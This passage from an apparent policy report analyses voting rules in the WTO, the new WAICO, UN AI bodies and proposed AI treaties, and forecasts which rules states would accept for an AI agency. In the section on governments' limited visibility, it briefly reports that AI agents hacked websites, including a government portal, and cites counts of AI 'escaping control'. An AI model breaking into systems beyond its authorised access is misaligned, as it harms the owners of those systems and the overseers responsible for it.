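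- The United States would let groups of members try out agreements outside the WTO and bring them in later if enough members supported them.

The proposals from Argentina and the United States would change the rule under which members add such agreements to the treaties. Every member, including India, would have to accept that change. Australia also argued that voting requires no amendment, because the treaty already permits it. The African Group and the African, Caribbean and Pacific (ACP) states replied that 75 years of practice have made consensus the operative rule.

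Many developing countries reject the diagnosis behind these proposals. At a meeting on 22 July 2026, the African and ACP groups, the least-developed countries, India, Brazil, Pakistan and Türkiye blamed the deadlock on unkept promises and unfair existing agreements. *WTO: Powerful bloc targets consensus rule sparking push-back from South* (Kanth, 2026) reported this from unnamed participants for the Third World Network, an advocacy group sympathetic to their position. One grievance goes back to 2003, when the United States blocked progress on farm subsidies and on the demands of four African cotton producers. The United States replied in July that members had fulfilled every mandate ministers had given them.

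These countries also see consensus as protection. The African and ACP groups argue that it gives every member an equal say, whatever its size or wealth. They also have practical reasons to worry about reforms such as a silence procedure, under which a proposal passes if nobody objects by a deadline. Naidu points out that a small delegation might consent simply because it lacked the staff to follow the matter.

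Wolfe and Ungphakorn call it naive to think that consensus protects the smallest members from pressure by the powerful, though small states can resist more easily by acting in groups. Consensus can also work against poor countries. In 2020, a group of academics and activists urged members to vote on suspending intellectual property rules during the COVID-19 pandemic because they feared a few rich states would block the proposal. Consensus also allowed India to block an investment agreement that about 90 developing countries supported.

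The developing countries' case is strongest for decisions that would impose new obligations on them. A majority of rich and middle-income exporters could otherwise rewrite the rules in its own favour, and the outvoted members would have little reason to obey. The reformers have a better case on optional agreements. The investment agreement would bind only the members that signed it, so nobody would have to force the losers to comply. But a country that gives up its veto over optional agreements also loses leverage over subjects it cares about more. India and others fear that such agreements will distract from older promises, so they may need progress on farm subsidies or food stocks before they accept a new rule, even one that would burden them little.

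The dispute was still unresolved after the July meeting. Members could not agree on what had caused the deadlock, although Australia argued that they could work on solutions anyway. In 2025, some members twice blocked the addition of an electronic commerce agreement to the WTO's treaties. The 66 members that had negotiated it then went ahead under interim arrangements outside the treaties. This avoids the veto, but leaves open whether the WTO's staff and dispute system may serve an agreement that not all members have accepted.

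### From students and trade to security

The experiments give good evidence that a unanimity requirement can cause delay by itself, because the groups faced the same task and differed only in the rule. They are much weaker evidence of how much delay to expect between governments. The students were anonymous, had no voters to answer to and were dividing a few pounds. A student who lost a vote would still go home with at least £4, whereas a state that loses a vote on its weapons or its borders may fear for its survival. The computer paid out every agreement automatically, so no student could break one.

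The WTO adds evidence from real governments with large interests at stake. It shows that a member may use a veto on one matter to gain something on another, and that a veto over appointments can disable a court even when no member alone can block its rulings. Both could happen in a security organization, since they depend on the rules, not on trade. But trade negotiators can often exchange a concession on textiles for one on patents, while a body deciding whether a state has broken an arms agreement may have nothing comparable to offer that state.

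Deadlock also has different consequences in trade and security. When WTO members cannot agree on new rules, the old ones remain in force and most trade continues. But an attack or a weapons programme may continue while a security body is deadlocked, so a year's delay that would only postpone modest gains in trade could be disastrous. The greater harm from delay might push governments to settle sooner, but it also lets a state demand more in return for its consent. We cannot tell from the student experiments or the WTO's record which effect would be larger.

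## Voting rules in existing and proposed AI bodies

Governments have chosen decision rules for several international bodies that deal with AI. None of these bodies can inspect a laboratory or stop a company from training a model, so their rules show what governments accept when losing a vote would do them little harm. They are an imperfect guide to what governments would accept in an AI agency with those powers.

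### The Shanghai agreement

The most formal of these bodies is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which will have its headquarters in Shanghai. China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed it in 2025, and representatives of 29 states signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Others soon followed. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 37 members, mostly in Asia, Africa and Latin America. They include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, but not the United States, India or any EU country. Cao and Sun (2026), in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, quote a ministry spokesman who put the number at 38 on 9 November.

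A state that signs the agreement must also ratify it before being committed to it. On 6 November, China became the first to ratify, through a decision of its legislature reprinted in Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). The agreement enters into force after three ratifications, so it then needed two more.

WAICO deals only with civilian AI. It is meant to match countries that need AI technology with suppliers, build skills, coordinate national strategies and technical standards, support open-source development and work with the UN. None of these tasks would let it verify what a company or government is doing. Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law who has analysed the text, raises the possibility that WAICO could adopt legally binding principles without a new treaty, but its stated task is to align and coordinate rules, not to impose them.

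A Council of all the members makes the decisions, and a Secretariat carries them out. Any state can join if the Council approves. A member can leave with at least one year's written notice, but it must still pay what it owes.

### How Article 7 counts votes

Under Article 7, the Council can decide only if at least two thirds of all members attend. Members first try to reach consensus. If they cannot do so "after every effort has been exhausted", a draft passes if two thirds of the members present and voting support it. Each member has one vote.

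| Members | Quorum | Yes votes needed if only a quorum votes | Yes votes needed if all vote | No votes that block if all vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 | 10 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 | 13 |

With 29 members, the two-thirds quorum is 20. If exactly 20 attend and all vote, 14 yes votes are enough, which is slightly less than half of the membership. Magliveras gives the figure as 13, but that is 65 percent of 20, just short of two thirds. Thirteen votes would be enough if one of the 20 abstained, assuming that WAICO follows the common practice of not counting abstentions.

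The result can therefore depend on attendance. When 20 members vote, 14 votes carry a draft and seven block it. When all 29 vote, it takes 20 to carry a draft and ten to block it. Ten members could also stop the Council from deciding anything by staying away, since only 19 would remain.

Magliveras warns that WAICO could start work with three members and take decisions with a single vote in favour. The quorum would then be two. With two members present, a single yes vote would be enough only if the other member abstained, because if both voted it would be only half of the total.

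The small starting number still matters because the first members may have to adopt the financial regulations and the Council's rules of procedure. When WAICO has three members, two of them could adopt a rule. If it later had 29 members and all of them voted, repealing that rule would take 20 votes, unless the rules of procedure set a different threshold. China has already ratified, so it would need only one partner to adopt such rules, though the other two members could also outvote it. The first members have reason to be careful, because signatories that dislike the early rules can decline to ratify.

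It also matters who decides that every effort at consensus has been exhausted. One member could block a vote indefinitely if that decision required consensus, but could only delay it if the chair or a majority could decide. WTO members can also vote when consensus fails, but they almost never do. WAICO's members might develop the same habit, which would give each of them a veto in practice, even though Article 7 does not give them one.

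### Numbers and uncertainty

WAICO's written rule fits V1, the conjecture that individual control falls as membership grows. WAICO had 29 founders at its signing, and any state can apply to join, so they could not know how many vetoes unanimity would create. In Blake and Payton's data, unanimity is already uncommon among organizations of this size that have no security or economic task.

This is only weak support, because most of the recent organizations in Gould's data also rely mainly on consensus. A founder that followed current practice without knowing of V1 could have written a similar text.

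No WAICO member has a formal veto, but this is poor evidence against V3, the conjecture that uncertainty leads states to keep more power to block decisions. The future of AI is highly uncertain, but V3 concerns uncertainty about how an institution's decisions will affect its members. A government that can't predict what AI will be able to do in ten years can still be fairly sure that a training programme or a shared technical standard won't seriously harm it. WAICO's narrow powers limit the damage from a bad vote, and its members can leave.

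### Why China has only one vote

WAICO is a more serious problem for V2, which predicts that control becomes more unequal as contributions do. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) values China's core AI industries at over 1.2 trillion yuan (about $175 billion) in 2025. SESEC notes that most members have limited technological capabilities. An organization meant to spread AI technology needs China far more than it needs Lesotho or Dominica. V2 therefore predicts extra votes, a veto or a reserved seat for China, but China has one vote. If all 29 original signatories were members and voted, China would need nine allies to block a decision.

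The most convincing explanation is that equal votes put little of what China contributes at risk. CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert comments from a Slovak think tank, reports that President Xi Jinping promised training for developing countries, cooperation centres with other regions and an AI weather warning system. China can decide how much of this to deliver. If the Council voted for a project that China disliked, China could decline to supply the technology or the money. Similarly, in the earlier example of ten states and a testing standard, nine could outvote the main producer but could not make it test its goods.

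China has less discretion over its annual dues. The Council sets them on a scale based on the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, and may also consider each state's level of development and ability to pay. If China paid half of the budget and the other 28 members split the rest equally, 20 of those members could pass a budget over China's objection while paying only about 36 percent of it. China accepted this possibility, perhaps because it expects the budget to be small. If WAICO ever spent large compulsory contributions, V2 would predict pressure to change the voting rule.

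China accepted equal votes in a body that coordinates and trains, but not in one that lends out Chinese capital. At the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which opened in Beijing in 2016 on China's initiative, votes depend mainly on capital. China holds over a quarter of them, enough to block the most important decisions, which need three quarters. This supports V2 for banks and suggests that unequal contributions lead to unequal votes mainly when members hand over control of something valuable.

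### Influence without votes

China may also expect to influence WAICO without extra votes. Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 argues in the CEIAS collection that institutions shape international practice by bringing governments together, training officials and setting technical standards. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, expects Chinese norms to spread through infrastructure and AI models more than through documents. The Shanghai headquarters could help China exert both kinds of influence, especially if China also supplies much of the staff.

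These are forecasts about an organization that had not started work. Informal influence is also an easy explanation, because it can fit any voting rule that gives a powerful state no privileges. Hosting an organization is not usually a substitute for votes. The United States hosts the IMF and the World Bank and still holds the largest share of votes in both. A better test would be a decision on which most members disagreed with China, such as the choice of a standard that favoured another country's technology. If members adopted China's preference anyway, informal influence would become a more plausible explanation.

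WAICO's funding rules partly limit this influence. WAICO can accept money from companies, individuals and other outside donors only if the Council approves it and it does not distort the organization's purposes. With 29 members voting, ten could block a donation from a Chinese company. Magliveras assumes that the clause on money from governments concerns non-members, so these conditions may not apply to extra contributions from the Chinese government.

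### The absence of the United States

Without the United States, China is the only frontier state in WAICO, meaning a state whose companies build the most capable AI systems, so it has less reason to fear a coalition led by a rival. In Maggi and Morelli's model, majority voting is also easier to sustain among states that tend to agree. Magliveras thinks several Western states and groups will never be interested in joining because they have their own rules, such as the EU's AI Act.

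But the membership could change. Any state may apply, and China alone could not block an American application if the Council decided on it under Article 7. If the United States joined, the same voting rule would apply to both countries. China must therefore have thought American membership unlikely, or thought that losing a vote in WAICO would do it little harm even with the United States as a member. Only a body with two frontier states and more at stake could show which of these reasons mattered more.

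The other members' outside options also help explain why China did not get more votes. Blablová describes WAICO mostly as a container for cooperation China already conducts with individual countries. A state that can get Chinese training or technology through a bilateral agreement has little reason to accept lower status in WAICO for the same benefits. China may want a large membership for the diplomatic support it brings. Blablová suggests the organization could give China a standing group of supporters for its positions at the UN.

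If China wants WAICO's members to support it at the UN, their contributions are more equal than they look, because each member has one vote in the General Assembly. WAICO would then fit V2 more closely. But an analyst can make almost any case fit V2 by choosing which contribution counts after seeing how the votes are allocated. The interpretation would be more convincing if China's private planning documents or the negotiating records showed that China had offered equal votes to attract more members.

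### Copying the UN

WAICO's founders may not have thought of equal votes as a concession. Schouten, Balasubramaniam and Love find in *Voting rights in treaties* (2024) that treaties typically give each member state one vote, often without saying so explicitly. The UN Charter requires two thirds of the members present and voting for the General Assembly's important decisions, and WAICO's Article 7 uses the same fraction, counted the same way. WAICO's scale of dues comes from another UN agency, the Universal Postal Union. Magliveras finds it unclear why the founders chose that system, but the choice is easier to understand if they were borrowing parts from the UN system than if they were designing every rule for AI.

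Copying and low stakes could both explain the choice of voting rule, because founders have less reason to design a new rule when they expect little harm from an ordinary one. The comparison with the infrastructure bank does not fully separate the two explanations, because a new development bank would naturally borrow the World Bank's system of unequal votes.

A change in WAICO's tasks could help show whether copying or V2 better explains its voting rules. Suppose its members created a shared pool of expensive computing power, with China supplying most of the chips. If they kept equal votes even though the Council could direct the use of those chips, copying would look more important. If China insisted on weighted votes or on a veto over its own equipment, that would support V2 with evidence from within a single organization.

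### The UN bodies and the Paris Call

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which set the terms for two AI bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 experts who serve as individuals, not as government representatives. The Secretary-General recommends the experts and the Assembly appoints them. Their annual report is supposed to inform policy without prescribing it.

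Governments therefore decide who sits on the AI panel, but none can veto its findings. By contrast, governments approve the UN climate panel's summary for policymakers line by line. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the AI panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The United States could not prevent the appointments, but the appointments imposed no limits on American companies.

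The Global Dialogue, where governments discuss AI, held its first session in July 2026. Its co-chairs produce a summary, so there is no binding decision for a government to block. Magliveras argues that neither body can produce binding rules and that nobody at the UN is discussing an AI treaty.

The vote on the panel is weak evidence of which rules states would accept in a new agency. The United States was outvoted under a rule it had accepted in 1945, for an Assembly whose resolutions mostly do not bind its members, and it did not have to agree to that rule again when the Assembly created the panel. WAICO's 38 members might coordinate their votes in the Assembly, but they hold only about a fifth of its 193 votes, too few to pass a resolution or to block one that needs two thirds.

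The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November 2026, has no voting rule because each signatory carries out its own commitments. The signatories include France and Canada but not the United States or China. They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common risk limits, The Next Web reported. No common body interprets these promises, so no state can veto an interpretation, and the other signatories cannot overrule one that decides testing is not appropriate.

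### What drafters have proposed

Specialists can draft proposals without getting governments to accept them, so the drafts show what they think a stronger institution would need but are not evidence that states would agree to it. WAICO provides some evidence of what states will accept, because 38 governments have joined in founding it, although signing commits them to less than ratifying would.

Forethought has suggested Intelsat, which built and ran a global satellite network from the 1960s, as a model for an international project to build advanced AI. Intelsat's members shared the cost and had votes based on their investment. Under the interim agreement of 1964, the United States began with 61 percent of the votes. The most important decisions needed at least 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member held, or 73.5 percent at the start. The United States could therefore block these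 decisions but needed other members' votes to pass them.

Its control weakened as other countries invested more. The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, generally capped any one governor's share of the board's votes at 40 percent. A substantive decision needed the support of either at least four governors with two thirds of the weighted votes, or all but three governors, whatever their weights. A governor with 40 percent could alone prevent a two-thirds vote but needed three others to block the second route, so a large investor could not stop a decision that nearly all the other governors supported.

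V2 applies easily to such a project because members mainly contribute money and technology, and they can measure at least the money. It is harder to apply to a treaty that restricts AI, because the most valuable thing a frontier state could contribute is its own restraint, which an investment formula would not count.

The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by two leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a draft treaty of this restrictive kind. Under Article XIV of the draft, the agency's technical staff could change specific definitions and implementation methods if a majority of its Executive Council agreed. Changing an article's basic purpose or the voting procedures would require a formal amendment, which any member could propose.

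This use of majority voting is very different from WAICO's. Suppose the treaty allowed companies to train models with up to 100 units of computing power, and the council lowered the limit to 10. The purpose of the rule would be the same, but a company that used 50 units would have to stop. Because the field changes so quickly, the drafters have good reason to let the agency revise technical details without waiting for every government to ratify an amendment. But a majority could then impose a large burden on a single state through a change that looks technical.

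The stricter procedure for changing the voting rule would prevent an ordinary council majority from removing the protection the rule gives. Barberà and Jackson's results suggest that having a separate procedure for such changes can make a voting rule last. However, the protection's value to an outvoted state also depends on who decides whether a new definition is broad enough to change the treaty's purpose. If the same council majority made that decision, it could avoid the amendment procedure by calling the change technical.

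## Which voting rules states would accept for an AI agency

An AI agency with more power than WAICO would probably need several voting rules, because issuing a scientific report, sharing a stock of chips and limiting training create different problems between states. In the autumn of 2026 governments said a good deal about AI but very little about voting rules for such an agency, so any forecast has to draw on both their stated aims and the record of older organizations.

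### AI in the theory's terms

The United States and China both have companies near the frontier, and the gap between them may be small. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models' answers, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 39 points, according to Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, as cited in Huxiu's Chinese commentary *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026). With that lead, the American model would win about 55 percent of direct comparisons. In September the six highest-rated models were American, and seven or eight of the top twenty were Chinese. Because these ratings measure which answers users prefer, they may understate the American lead on harder tasks, such as research.

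Computing power seems less evenly divided. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the best Nvidia chip China could buy, even with a licence, was the second-tier H200. He also said that China's own chips were probably many years behind (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Bessent has an interest in making American export controls look effective, but they do give the United States a form of power that China lacks.

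More than two states matter, however, because a company that cannot train a model at home may be able to rent computers abroad. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) reported that in November the US Commerce Department issued a licensing rule for advanced American chips, covering data centres in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The rule was meant to stop China from using computing power in other countries. A limit on AI development would probably need the cooperation of such host countries, even if none of them builds frontier models.

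Uncertainty about the state of the world is high. Executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to go ahead at full speed, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Commercial interests may explain part of this split, so it only roughly indicates how much experts disagree.

The effect of a limit would also change as the technology improved. Suppose a treaty caps training runs at 100 units of computing power, and better methods each year halve the computing power needed for a given ability. After three years, a run at the cap achieves what would have taken 800 units at the start. Members must then lower the cap or accept more capable systems. A government that joins today cannot know which they will choose, and conjecture V3 predicts that it will want a way to block the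 decision.

Governments also find it hard to see what AI developers are doing. Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government portal, and how other laboratories then reported similar incidents. So outsiders depend partly on what companies choose to disclose. According to Huxiu, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies on 8 September of distillation, or training a model on a rival's outputs.

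Koremenos and colleagues contrast two kinds of uncertainty in the late Cold War, when each superpower knew the size of the other's forces fairly well but was unsure of its intentions. With AI, governments seem unsure of both their rivals' capabilities and their intentions, which makes cheating harder to deter.

Who would lose from a limit depends on what it restricts. A cap on the largest training runs would probably hurt American companies most, because they have better access to chips. A ban on releasing the weights of capable models, meaning the files that let anyone run them, would probably hurt Chinese companies more. The economist Alicia García Herrero argues in the CEIAS collection that China is trying to make such open models the world's default, especially in developing countries, where cost matters most. Developing countries would gain from safer systems, but some would lose cheap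 models under a ban on open release, so a majority for strict limits is not certain even among states without frontier companies.

### What governments want

President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that AI was almost completely good but that its bad elements needed careful management. Business Standard quotes him as then saying "we oppose any form of robust regulation", but Hürriyet Daily News has "globalist" instead of "robust". Opposition to "globalist" regulation might still allow limits agreed with China alone, whereas opposition to "robust" regulation would rule out strong limits from any source. Under either wording, the United States is unlikely to join a universal body that can restrict American companies against its will.

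The Trump administration has been willing to make narrow arrangements with China. In September Bessent proposed that the two countries warn each other about serious AI incidents, in talks that left out chip export controls (Stanciuc 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The leaders' summit in Washington that month ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy 2026, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of*). Both governments then announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue in November (ABC News 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*).

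In September, Trump was reluctant to add guardrails to AI because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But before Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. After the meeting, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Neither the exchange nor the agreement would let another government, or a group of governments, overrule the United States or China.

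China's acceptance of majority voting in WAICO is weak evidence that it would let other states limit what Chinese companies develop. Xi called in Shenzhen for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), and China supports a larger role for intergovernmental bodies. But Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19 argues in the CEIAS collection that China combines this support with a strong idea of sovereignty, under which each state chooses its own AI technologies.

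Middle powers, meaning states with some influence in AI but no leading developer, do not share one position. France and Canada signed the Paris Call, while Serbia and Brazil joined WAICO. Singapore and Malaysia have data centres that depend on American chips. Most of these states would probably want an agency in which the two frontier states could not decide everything between themselves, but this is an inference from their interests.

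Developing countries have asked mainly for capacity and a voice. At a summit on AI safety in Barbados in November, participants proposed regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that train and run AI models. Governments, businesses and philanthropies would jointly provide the pools to give countries a basic level of computing power. Prime Minister Mia Mottley said participants had also urged support for an initiative to keep frontier models under human control, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

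At the same summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight. He suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements (*UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, The Express Tribune, 2026). He also said that countries exposed to the technology should have a voice in decisions about it (*UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence*, EconoTimes, 2026). A voice could mean anything from the right to speak to an equal vote, so his call is compatible with most of the rules states might choose.

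### Forecasts for five tasks

The rules and percentages in the table are inferences. Each percentage is a rough judgement of how likely the rule is, assuming governments, including at least one frontier state, create a body for that task in the next few years. They may well not create one, particularly for binding limits.

| Task | Main problem | Expected rule | Confidence | What would refute the forecast |
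|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | uncertainty about the state of the world | governments appoint experts by majority, and the experts approve their own findings | 85% | a new panel whose findings one government can block |
| Technical standards and incident reporting | distribution; uncertainty about behaviour | consensus, then a qualified majority for voluntary standards; each state decides which incidents to report | 75% | a frontier state lets a majority order it to disclose an incident, or obtains a veto over voluntary standards |
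| Funds and access to technology | unequal contributions; distribution | votes weighted by contribution, or separate majorities of contributors and members | 65% | a frontier state gives large sums to a fund that decides only by equal votes |
| Inspection findings | uncertainty about behaviour; enforcement | a board decides by majority, but penalties need a separate decision | 50% | a treaty lets a frontier state block a finding about itself, or attaches penalties to the board's vote |
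| Binding limits on development | enforcement; uncertainty about the state of the world | each frontier state must consent, and so must a majority of the other members | 90% for consent, 55% for the added majority | a frontier state accepts that others can tighten its limits without its consent |

### Scientific assessment

Governments have the least to fear from a report that only describes risks. Confidence in this forecast is high because the UN's AI panel already follows the expected rule, and the forecast is mostly that later panels will copy it.

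States do not always accept a majority fallback for non-binding work. Forethought lists the UN climate panel among the bodies that decide by unanimity, although its reports are not binding. One likely reason is that the reports influence negotiations in which governments have to accept costs, so governments care about the wording of each line.

Governments could also seek to approve an AI panel's findings. Suppose a treaty required companies to pause training once the panel found that models could carry out a certain kind of cyberattack on their own. The finding would then in effect restrict those companies, so governments would want to approve it first. If the agency's founders want independent findings, they could write the treaty so that findings don't automatically trigger obligations.

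### Standards and incident reports

Choosing a voluntary standard is similar to the earlier example of choosing between two testing standards, so a majority can settle the choice without having to enforce it. WAICO's members have already agreed to a two-thirds vote when consensus fails, which supports the expectation that states would accept consensus with a majority vote as the fallback.

The forecast could be wrong if voluntary standards became hard to avoid. If banks and governments bought only certified models, a standard that treated open release as unsafe could shut Chinese companies out of much of the market. China would then have reason to demand a veto even though the standard was formally optional. The United States could likewise want a veto over a standard that required its companies to show outside inspectors their unreleased models.

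Incident reporting differs because each state holds information that the others need. Members can vote on which incidents should be reported, but the vote cannot reveal an incident that a member has kept secret. Suppose each warning harms the sender by 1, through embarrassment or lost secrets, and benefits the state that receives it by 3. If two states have one incident each and exchange warnings, both gain 2. If state A has three incidents and state B has one, A loses 3 by sending its warnings and gains 3 from B's, so it is no better off, while B gains 8 overall. With a fourth incident, A would do better to leave. A state with many advanced systems may therefore want a narrow definition of a reportable incident, or the right to apply the definition itself.

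The American and Chinese governments already face this problem. Huxiu reported that they had not agreed who would decide whether an incident seriously threatened national security, and that China did not want one side to set the definition alone. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that by mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

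Definitions can greatly change the number of reports. Huxiu cites Stanford's count of 362 AI safety incidents in 2025 and a British organization's count of 1,664 cases of AI escaping control by August 2026. The periods differ and incidents have become more common, but the counts probably also include different kinds of event. Governments that agreed to report "serious incidents" could expect very different numbers of reports.

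They might still accept a common definition if they faced some danger. Huxiu recounts a CNN report that an American military AI analysis wrongly identified a Chinese cargo ship as carrying nuclear components to Iran. American forces had begun preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst rejected the analysis. CNN published the story two days before the September talks. Huxiu's author suggests that it led to the alert channel, but neither government has linked the two, and the timing alone does not show that it did.

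### Money and chips

Development banks weight votes by contribution, and smaller contributors often accept this. According to Forethought, Britain has about 3 percent of the votes in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, and the Netherlands has about 1 percent. Contributors to an AI fund that lent money or bought chips would likewise want some control over how it used their money.

Weighted voting would be harder for the countries that asked for the chips to accept. Forethought notes that developing countries have long opposed it, though some accepted it in development banks. Suppose five contributors each supply 16 percent of a fund's money, and 35 other members supply the remaining 20 percent between them. If votes were weighted by money, any four of the five contributors could form a majority. If votes were equal, 21 of the other members could. A double majority, which requires a majority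 under both counts, could be a compromise.

If decisions needed both a majority of members and a majority of the money, neither the five contributors nor the other members could pass one alone. The contributors would need at least 16 of the other members, and the other members would need at least two contributors. Four contributors together could block a decision, but a single contributor could not.

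Some World Bank affiliates already use rules of this kind. The International Development Association, which supports the poorest countries, can amend its articles only if three fifths of its members, holding four fifths of the votes, agree. The Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency, which insures investors, gives rich countries as a group the same total votes as developing countries, according to Forethought. This equal split may be a better model for governing shared computing power than the World Bank's own voting rules, because it protects contributors without leaving poorer members in a permanent minority.

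These precedents support the second expectation, that states will use contributor-weighted or double majorities for decisions about money, but contributors have other ways to keep control. China can offer training and technology directly to individual countries rather than through WAICO. The United States can refuse to license chips. Either might accept equal votes in a fund if it could stop supplying whatever the fund misused. The expectation therefore applies mainly to large contributions that members cannot take back.

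Private donors make the forecast less certain. The participants in Barbados wanted businesses and philanthropies to help pay for the chips, which would make the pools less like a development bank and more like Gavi, the vaccine alliance. Forethought lists Gavi as deciding by majority and notes that it is not a regular intergovernmental organization. A computing fund could give donors and recipients seats on its board instead of weighting votes by financial contribution.

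### Inspection findings

Rational design theory has no conjecture about how uncertainty over behaviour affects voting rules, so this forecast depends mainly on precedent. A majority of the IAEA's board could report Iran to the Security Council, but the Council decided on penalties. This arrangement makes the board's majority vote less dangerous for the five states with vetoes in the Council.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the five nuclear powers it recognizes to accept the same inspections as other members. An AI agency that gave the United States and China a similar exemption would miss the companies that matter most, so both would have to accept a voting rule that could lead to a finding against them.

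States might worry about mistakes as well as politics. Suppose inspectors reach the right answer 90 percent of the time, and 50 of every 1,000 inspections concern a real breach. The inspectors would detect 45 of the breaches but also make 95 false accusations, so about two thirds of their accusations would be false. If a second, independent team with the same accuracy had to confirm each accusation, only about a fifth of the confirmed accusations would be false.

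A veto would stop true accusations as well as false ones. A second inspection, followed by a majority vote if doubts remained, would protect innocent states better. Governments that wanted the agency to work should therefore prefer a good confirmation procedure to a veto, though a government that planned to cheat would prefer the veto.

Confidence in this forecast is only 50 percent because either half could fail. Bessent has called some Chinese models dangerous and wants American companies to keep their lead, so the United States may not trust a board that includes China's partners. China may expect a board to repeat American accusations. Each country could demand the right to block findings about itself. On the other hand, the two might agree on automatic penalties if each feared the other's cheating more than being falsely accused itself.

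Guterres's call for independent oversight is a reason to let technical staff establish the facts. Governments might then vote only on whether to adopt the staff's report. They could also use the WTO's reverse consensus rule, under which a finding stands unless every member rejects it. A frontier state would accept this more easily if the finding were published but had no other consequence.

### Binding limits

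The case for frontier-state consent is much stronger. Suppose an agency will vote on ten limits. Nine are worth 1 each to every member. The tenth is worth 1 to most members but -15 to a frontier state, because it would stop that state's most valuable project. If a majority decides, the frontier state expects to lose 6 in total and stays out. If its consent is required, it joins, blocks the tenth limit and gains 9. The other members also gain 9, which is more than they would get from limits that did not apply to the frontier state.

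V2 and V3 both predict this rule, because no other state can substitute for a frontier state's restraint, and frontier states can't foresee which limits the agency will propose. Older organizations also fit the pattern. Forethought finds that their strictest voting rules usually apply to decisions about money, security or changes to the treaty. The Trump administration opposes robust regulation, so it too is unlikely to accept a rule that lets other governments impose it.

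"Consent" here means a veto, a right to opt out of a new limit, or a requirement that each state ratify the limit. A right to leave the treaty does not count, since nearly any treaty could then qualify. The forecast would be wrong if the United States or China ratified a treaty like the draft in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under which a council majority could tighten a limit by changing a technical definition.

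The added majority requirement is less certain. Other members would want it because two frontier states could otherwise adopt limits that suited only themselves, such as limits that stopped new competitors but let the two keep their own systems. The Security Council's voting rule came from a similar bargain. According to Forethought, the permanent members insisted on the veto and the other states on a qualified majority.

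The frontier states may see little reason to give other members a vote that could block decisions, because if the frontier states agree between themselves, that vote can only delay or prevent what they want. They would need support mainly from members that host data centres, supply equipment or could develop rival systems. Malaysia, which hosts data centres, therefore has more influence over the choice of voting rule than a state with none, even if each had one vote.

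Intelsat offers a possible compromise on speed. Under its interim agreement, the United States at first needed some European votes to pass an important decision. After 60 days the threshold fell by four percentage points, and the United States no longer needed any European backing, according to Forethought. An AI treaty could require a majority of the other members at first and a smaller share after two months. The frontier states would still have to agree, but the other members could not delay a limit for long.

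Frontier states might also accept a weaker form of consent, in which they keep a veto over new kinds of limits but let a majority adjust existing limits within a fixed range, such as 20 percent a year. The fixed range would reduce the uncertainty that leads these states to want vetoes. However, the adjustments might not be enough if the technology improved much faster than the range allowed.

### A small club or a universal body

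States could also avoid a vote among many members by starting with a few. Koremenos and colleagues cite Kenneth Oye's argument that a series of two-state agreements can sometimes solve a problem shared by many states, but add that this fails when success requires everyone to act. The alert channel between the United States and China works with two members, but a limit on AI training would work with two only if companies could not move their projects elsewhere.

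A small club that requires unanimity can reach agreement less often than a large body in which only a few states have vetoes. Suppose each state decides independently, two frontier states each accept half of all proposed limits, and every other state accepts 90 percent. The two frontier states alone would adopt 25 percent of proposals. A club of eight that included both would adopt only about 13 percent, because any of the other six could also block a proposal. A body of 40 would adopt almost 25 percent if only the frontier states had vetoes and a majority of the other 38 had to agree. If all 40 had vetoes, the body would adopt less than 0.5 percent.

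The comparison changes if the club chooses members that think alike. If the other six members each accepted 98 percent of proposals, the club of eight would adopt about 22 percent. The comparison also changes if the 38 states in the large body vote as blocs, because two or three blocs could then reject every limit.

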